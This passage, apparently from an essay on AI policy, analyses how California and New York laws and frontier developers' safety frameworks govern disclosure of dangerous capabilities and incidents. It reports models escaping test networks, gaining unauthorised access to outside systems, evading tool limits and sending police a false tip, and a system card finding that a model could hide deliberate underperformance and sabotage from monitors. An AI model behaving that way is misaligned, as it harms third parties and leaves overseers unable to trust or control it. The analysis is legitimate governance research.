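| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

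### California's first year

Nobody outside the state government and the developers can tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. The evidence so far comes mostly from people who want to change the law or help the state apply it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, gives the most sympathetic account of SB 53. Singer and his co-writers explain that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check what they say. The aim is to gather evidence for later policies. They call the law "a critical first step", but want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another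 now works at Cal OES and an adviser has moved to OpenAI, so the group understands how the law works in practice but isn't entirely detached from it.

Events that year tested the law's definition of an incident. Singer and colleagues report that models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

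Developers may not have had to report any of the past year's AI incidents. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it unclear whether any of them met SB 53's threshold, including what it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face attack. Much of what people know about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them. Bauer-Kahan is promoting a bill, but the wording of SB 53 supports her concern.

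Suppose that during a hacking test, a model escapes from the test network and breaks into another company's server. If nobody dies or is injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion, the event doesn't fit the three kinds of incident that require harm. The developer must then consider the rule on deception, but the model may not have deceived its developer, even though it attacked an outsider. The developer also designed the test to provoke hacking, though not escape, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion for tests applies.

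SB 53 mostly requires disclosure only after someone has been harmed, and the escapes of 2026 apparently didn't cause the required kind of harm. They were still useful warnings about what a more capable model might do. The harm requirement is a larger problem than the unclear definition of "material," and a clearer definition would not have solved most of it.

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for changing the law. According to the Governor, they would expand incident reporting, have the state instead of the companies set baseline safety standards, and require developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. They would also let the state order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency, and let it limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

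Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. The legislature may still change or reject it. The bill would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the kind of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026. Developers would have to report these incidents within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same as Europe's. Under the bill, a developer could have a catastrophic risk to assess because its model was improving AI systems, even if no one could yet say which attack or accident might follow.

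His commentary also treats "dangerous capability" as one of the bill's key terms. The concept came up earlier in California's debate, when the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded in September 2025 that SB 53's drafters had merged "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. A separate term would make it easier to require disclosure of what a model can do without first establishing how likely someone is to use it for harm.

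AB 1 would require developers to assess catastrophic risk before they use a model internally, as well as before release. These assessments could inform the state about unreleased models if developers had to report the results. The state would also assign evaluators to work inside large developers, which the bill defines as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. These evaluators could see a worrying result before the developer had decided how to classify it. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

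With a 24-hour deadline, developers would probably report some events before they understood them, as companies did under the SEC's rule on cyberattacks. But a mistaken report to an emergency agency does less damage than a mistaken announcement to investors, and SB 53 already lets developers amend their incident reports when they learn more.

Mowshowitz endorses AB 1, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. California's attorney general is co-sponsoring the bill. Mowshowitz reports that several OpenAI employees and one Google DeepMind employee have spoken in favour of it as individuals, not for their companies.

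### Who decides what is material

Defenders of broad wording argue that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, uses this argument to defend mandatory disclosure as the first step in regulating AI. If the legislature had listed specific test results in 2025, it could easily have left out abilities that models gained in 2026. The phrase "foreseeable and material" applies to a new danger as soon as a developer can foresee it. SB 53 also lets developers use assessment methods that legislators hadn't heard of.

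Critics object that broad wording leaves too much to developers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that an early version of SB 53 set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a national law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. The group preferred the first version of the RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

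In Hackenbrack and Nelson's experiment, auditors read a vague phrase in whichever way suited their firm, which supports the critics on this point. No court seems to have ruled on SB 53's wording yet, so a developer that chooses a convenient reading faces little contrary case law.

From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. This requirement doesn't cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", which determine what those developers have to disclose. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would still have to pass any change.

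A rule can stay flexible without letting companies decide what it means if a regulator has the power to interpret it, as the SEC's staff did for cyberattack reports in 2024. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking powers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The department could publish examples of events that developers must report and revise them as models change, though a developer might challenge in court any example that went beyond the statute. Its first chance to do so will come when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

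## How AI developers report dangerous capabilities

State and European laws let developers choose their own capability thresholds, so what outsiders learn about a dangerous model depends heavily on the developer's safety framework. Usually, the developer first tests the model, often with its safeguards switched off, and senior staff then compare the results with the framework's thresholds. If they decide the model has crossed one or might have, the developer strengthens its safeguards and explains why in a system card or a separate announcement.

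Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A higher rating can therefore be expensive, because it can delay research as well as sales.

### Thresholds without probabilities

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey from the AI evaluation organisation METR, collects the wording twelve companies were using in December 2025. The table shows how three of them described risk in general and their lower threshold for help with biological and similar weapons.

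| Developer | Ability that crosses the threshold | Words for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Safeguards should reduce risk to "acceptable levels" |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats | The ability would "significantly increase existing risk vectors" |
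| Google DeepMind | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | The model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" |

These thresholds describe what a model can do, and none includes a probability that someone will use the model to do it. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" describe how much the model helps, so, unlike the accounting tiers, they can't be translated into percentages.

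Google's wording comes closest to the formula p × B, because expected harm is a probability multiplied by a loss. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2%. Expected harm rises by one death a year, but the wording doesn't specify whether that increase crosses the threshold.

OpenAI says it compares a new model with the tools available in 2021, and Google says it compares one with a world without generative AI. If they used competitors' models as the comparison instead, a model that gave novices a great deal of help could count as adding nothing, because another company's model already gave the same help.

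Microsoft, which also uses thresholds defined in words, argues that they offer "important flexibility" while methods for assessing AI risk are still developing. This flexibility also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a company has applied its own threshold.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Of the twelve policies in METR's survey, nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. The survey records whether a policy includes each element, not how firm the commitment is. For example, it counts xAI's policy as having thresholds, although the policy describes them as thresholds the company "may utilize".

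Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how much these frameworks commit companies to do. The researchers, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored twelve frameworks on each. Each score comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement, so a company can check or dispute it.

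Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new science. The gap between the median and the best available practices was largest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best practices added up to 75%.

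Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. A company could, for example, commit to keeping the yearly chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths below 1 in 10,000. The companies often defined their thresholds with words such as "severe" and "acceptable" but gave no measurable conditions. An outsider can't tell whether a capability threshold is in the right place if the company hasn't specified how much risk the threshold is supposed to prevent.

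Stelling and colleagues caution that these percentages rate written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and that the scoring involved subjective judgment. Their benchmark also comes from an earlier framework led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the evaluation, so the scores partly measure how closely companies follow one group's idea of good practice. The finding about risk tolerance depends less on that group's judgment, because anyone can check whether the documents state a probability.

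Most of the frameworks also let companies decide later whether to take major steps like pausing development, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". It was often unclear who would make the final decision. Several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, which the researchers thought could lower standards across the industry.

### Acting on what a test can't exclude

A developer can apply stricter safeguards before it has proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set known as AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't determined that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models.

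OpenAI reached a similar position on biology in steps. According to METR's survey, OpenAI had described versions of its deep research model without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold and set out the safeguards it was preparing. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

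Google instead leaves a margin by setting alert thresholds below its formal ones, much as the rule-maker in Dye's model sets the official threshold at 45 to catch everyone above 50. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for help with such weapons.

A "cannot rule out" standard works like the international accounting rule, under which a company must disclose a possible loss unless the chance is remote. The developer must act unless it can show that the danger is low, which it can rarely do with a small test. Suppose 20 novices use a model and none produces a workable plan for a weapon. If the true success rate were 10%, all 20 would still fail about 12% of the time, so the developer can't confidently exclude a 10% rate. If 300 novices all failed, it could exclude even a 1% rate, because at that rate all 300 would fail only about 5% of the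 time.

The rule for when a developer must add safeguards affects its incentive to test. If safeguards are required only after a danger is proven, the developer benefits from running a small test that is unlikely to find any. A precautionary rule removes that benefit by requiring safeguards unless the developer can rule the danger out, so a developer that runs only a small test still has to add them and pay for them. A badly run test can still defeat the precautionary rule, because the developer may mistake a model's poor performance for a lack of ability.

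No test can rule out a danger completely, so staff who say they have ruled one out must have in mind some level of doubt they will accept. None of these announcements included that level. Two developers could both report that they had ruled out a danger when one meant a chance below 10% and the other meant a chance below 0.1%.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

In August 2026, OpenAI applied the precautionary trigger to its highest rating. Based on tests from the previous few days, the company concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day.

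A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, and promised to involve government agencies and outside testers.

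OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that the model met the threshold, which had previously been in doubt. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen material from this test in training, so it built another from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In this second test, Astra found and used two flaws that weren't publicly known. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

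OpenAI worded the threshold the same way in both announcements, so it didn't change the standard while deciding whether Astra had met it. It could have argued that Astra fell short, because the threshold doesn't define "many" systems and the published examples of the experts' work covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test in which Astra solved 39% of hard hacking challenges, compared with 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the challenges in the top "Elite" category, which OpenAI could have cited as a reason to withhold the rating.

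OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The company concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but again gave no probability, and readers can't calculate one from the published figures. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts aren't independent in practice, and OpenAI has other safeguards that check requests and block users, so the real chance could be far lower.

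OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also discloses a doubt about a safety case, much like the invented example of the monitor that reads a model's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When pushed to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. These results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

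The doubt appears fifth in a list of seven points, most of which report improvements. Fanning's experiment suggests that such an order could make the doubt seem less serious, but OpenAI stated plainly, in a separate heading, that the model had become harder to monitor. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to explain that not observing failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting. Journalists who wrote about the card on the first day would have missed this addition, though a change log at the top of the card records it.

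### What outside testers found

A company's rating of its own model is more convincing if someone else can test it. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, provides such a test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier network with weak defences, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

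The new network, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
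| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute considered the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. The results are evidence about what the models can do, not about how likely an attack is. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute tested that model from 10 to 13 November, before its mid-month release, but did not publish the results until 1 December. People relying on public information therefore had to trust OpenAI's rating for about two weeks after the release.

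### Weak tests and late ones

A developer could easily underestimate a model by stopping its test runs too early, as the times in the table show. The fastest successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If the institute had stopped every run after five hours, the model would have failed all 12. With a limit of 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half of its runs. A developer could choose a five-hour limit only to save money, and then truthfully report that its model had never broken into the network.

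This is the easy kind of manipulation in Dye's model. Readers can't detect it from a system card that gives only the score. They would also need to know the time limit, the budget, the tools, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI did report that its published cyber results for Astra came from the less restricted version for vetted defenders, which makes an underestimate less likely. But it also found that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance, so a developer could run an honest test and still get a misleading score.

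Late testing, like poor testing, can leave a dangerous capability undetected. A developer that waits until just before release may have crossed a threshold months earlier without noticing, and by the time it tests, it has a launch date to meet. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. SaferAI called the revised policy as a whole a step backwards, mainly because it made thresholds and safeguards less precise. Both could be right about the longer interval, since slower testing may be better at finding a danger but will find it later.

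Reports can also be late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google explained that it considered the release experimental, but critics replied that the public was already using the model. A company's definition of "release" can therefore determine when it has to report, just as the definition of a score can determine whether it has to report at all.

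### Rules that changed as models improved

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. The table gives four public examples. Google's concerns the wording of a capability threshold, while the other three are changes to how a company tests for a threshold or what it must do after crossing one.

| Revision | Old version | New version | Developer's reason | Critics' reading |
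|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" | Require such tests only if OpenAI releases the model's weights | None in its list of changes | Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, called it a quiet reduction in safety commitments |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers theft by employees with access to systems that process model weights | Excludes these employees as "sophisticated insiders" | Considered the change minor | Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered it a weaker requirement |
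| Google, September 2025 | "Significantly assist a low-resourced actor" in ways that make mass casualties substantially more achievable | Add "expected harm at severe scale" | Sharper focus on the most critical threats | Stelling and colleagues object generally to words like "severe" that have no measurable conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | Delay only if Anthropic leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant | Pausing alone achieves little if rivals continue | Chris Painter of METR worried that danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm |

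The first revision matters because fine-tuning, or training a model further on a narrow task, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. The same model may score lower when tested without fine-tuning, even if the threshold stays the same. It is harder to tell whether Google's revision raises or lowers its threshold. The new wording drops the reference to mass casualties, which could lower the threshold, but nobody outside the company can tell how much expected harm is now required.

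The second revision has the most suspicious date, because Anthropic made it eight days before first applying ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic may have changed the standard to match what it was already doing. But a company about to apply a standard for the first time is also likely to discover that part of it is impractical or badly worded. The date can't show which explanation is true.

Companies could make such changes easier to judge by logging and explaining them. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders otherwise can't easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment. A developer could also report its latest model's results under both the old version and the new one. If the results are the same, the revision didn't loosen the requirements for that model.

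### A false tip and flaws in cryptography

Frameworks mostly cover what a model might do. Developers also have to decide when to disclose something a model has already done or found, and whom to tell first. Two disclosures from late 2026 show very different choices.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

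Anthropic made the incident public on 9 October, 83 days later. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on paid data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. The company briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

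After Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia case, the police marked it as spam and never investigated it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". The police said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", as quoted in the headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). A threshold based on deaths or dollars would miss this kind of harm, and no state law clearly required Anthropic to report it.

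The complaint combines the time Anthropic took to notice the tip with the time it took to tell anyone. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery limits only the delay in telling. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long discovery can take. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a hacking test. Anthropic later searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases but missed this one, then found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

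An outside review helped uncover the incident about seven months after it happened. Under a rule that requires a report within 15 days of discovery, Anthropic could have reported it on time in late August, but a developer that never searched would have had no deadline.

In the second disclosure, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer federal standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will switch their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

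| | Actions on real websites | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer disclosed | Things its models had done | Flaws that others could exploit |
| Who heard before the public | Timing unclear for the White House and affected agencies | US government |
| When the public heard | 83 days after the false tip | Unknown time after discovery |
| What the developer withheld | Names of organisations and some details | Algorithms, methods and exact dates |

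The case for the order in December is strong. An attacker who knows which algorithm is weak can search for the flaw much more easily, while the government can start replacing vulnerable systems without a public announcement. In the formula p* = C/B, publishing the details would have had a high cost, C, and a confidential report gave much of the benefit, B. Ding's model also supports using a confidential channel.

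But a partial disclosure can confuse the people it leaves out. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, in a statement of its own, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their message.

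Organisations that depend on the affected cryptography also have less information than the Philadelphia police had. The police knew what the model had sent them and when, so they could work out the delay and complain about it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they haven't published the exact dates needed to check this.

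## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and its research threshold

The SEC publishes every version of a prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to potential shareholders, so outsiders can see exactly when a company made each statement to investors. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. In those two weeks, the company went from warning about AI in general to stating that it had met a capability threshold in its own safety policy, which concerns how far AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had already reported on the threshold in August under that policy, so readers can compare what it disclosed about the same threshold under two sets of rules.

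### From general warnings to a threshold met

Parekh (*AI*, 2026) counted 94 pages of risks in the October version of the prospectus. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). Any frontier developer could have written either warning.

The amendment of 2 November mainly added third-quarter financial results, but Anthropic also changed the risk factors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the new passage, in which Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

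Eight days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the definition. It based this conclusion on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

### How a forecast can cross a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

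- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling means making two years' worth of progress in one. The earlier rate is the pace without much help from AI. The new pace has to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect and the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models.

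Because the threshold uses the word "expect", a forecast can trigger it. Suppose a measure of AI ability used to rise by 10 points a year. It rose by 18 points last year, and the company expects its next models to raise the pace to 21. The company has met the first condition because the expected pace is more than double the old one, even though the observed pace is not.

A forecast gives the company time to prepare. If it waited a year to confirm that the pace of progress had doubled, its models would already have advanced by two years' worth at the old pace. But outsiders can hardly check a forecast about models they have never seen. The definition also uses "expect", "plausible" and "likely" without giving a percentage for any of them, much like the accounting tiers. Investors who read the November amendment couldn't tell whether Anthropic thought a doubling was 55% or 95% likely.

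Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger change in researchers' work. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, because the rate of improvement rises only with the square root of labour productivity. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. Her figure depends heavily on these simple assumptions, but it suggests that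 AI could transform the work inside a company well before the company reaches the threshold.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, whether the company must delay development has depended largely on what its competitors are doing. The policy does require an outside review of any Risk Report, the company's regular public assessment of its models, if the report covers models past this threshold and Anthropic has redacted it heavily. In Dye's model, a company has less reason to stay below a line when crossing it has milder consequences, so the rewrite may have made the November statement easier to make.

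Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again on 8 July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision specified that AI merely keeping progress from slowing down wouldn't count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of self-reinforcing acceleration. This removed one way of meeting the threshold a week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR later reviewed. The timing looks convenient, but the explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic declared the threshold met under the revised wording only four months later.

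### What METR measured

Between the two amendments, on 5 November, METR published an outside estimate of the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

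METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based its main calculation on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Method | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
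| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Some of these figures are above two and some are below, so the index alone can't show whether Anthropic had met the doubling condition by observation. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes other developers' models: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

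METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would satisfy the condition about automated research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is relevant to the remaining condition. However, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica considers it unclear how well the findings apply to messier work.

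Cotra concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing for herself and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. She published this on 6 November, four days before Anthropic told investors the same thing. She based her conclusion on measured progress, while Anthropic based its own on what it expected.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

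Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Ding's model partly supports this reason, because a rival in the model speeds up after learning that a leading lab has made progress. But the rival reacts to the warning itself, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish the finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. The redactions could therefore hide how Anthropic achieved the speed-up, but not the speed-up itself. They would also protect ordinary trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is dangerous to share and how much is only commercially valuable.

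METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. IAS 37 also lets companies withhold prejudicial details if they say they are doing so, but only in rare cases, whereas Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence on this question.

Access to evidence and freedom to publish don't always go together. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers relied solely on the internal report, so they had far less secret material to reveal.

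### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

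METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. It judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3.

The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate, so this is a less serious case than false reporting. It shows that a yes-or-no threshold can conceal differences in probability, much as the 50% test for tax reserves hides the difference between a 45% chance and a 5% one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the early warning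 threshold.

This was METR's second criticism of how Anthropic had reported on automated research. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions.

### Three filings and three tiers

Anthropic's filings could be read as moving through the tiers that accountants use for uncertain losses. In October, Anthropic gave general warnings, as if crossing the threshold were still a remote prospect. On 2 November it described crossing the threshold as a real possibility, and on 10 November it treated the threshold as met. Unlike General Motors, whose procedures often left out the middle tier for recalls, Anthropic used that tier, but only for eight days.

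Including the August reports makes the middle stage look much longer.

| Date | Anthropic's position | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| August | Speed-up "not yet" a factor of two | Public |
| August | "Plausible" that it exceeds two | Board, some employees and METR |
| 2 November | "May imminently meet" the definition | Public |
| 10 November | Has met the definition | Public |

If the matter had been a lawsuit rather than a research threshold, an outcome that the company privately considered plausible in August would probably have counted as "reasonably possible," and the company would have had to disclose it then. Investors first read of the possibility about eleven weeks later. The information was not confined to one department, since Anthropic's policy requires it to share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees.

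The SEC accused Mylan of describing something that had already happened as only a possibility. If Anthropic had crossed its threshold in July, its phrase "may imminently meet" would have had the same fault. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the Medicaid agency had told Mylan plainly that it was wrong, while nobody had told Anthropic that it had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's own estimate was slightly below two.

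The analogy with the tiers fails in a more basic way because the tiers measure the chance of a loss, while Anthropic's threshold measures the speed of research. A company can be certain that its research has doubled in speed and still think a disaster unlikely, as METR and Anthropic did about the July models. The filings therefore show growing confidence that Anthropic had a particular ability, but not how likely it thought that ability was to cause harm.

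Accounting rules don't let a company record a loss on an uninsured warehouse just because it expects a fire next year, whereas Anthropic's threshold is designed to count an expected change before it happens. Anthropic's statement also didn't lead to an entry in its accounts, as a probable and estimable loss would have.

### Boilerplate and a sentence that changed

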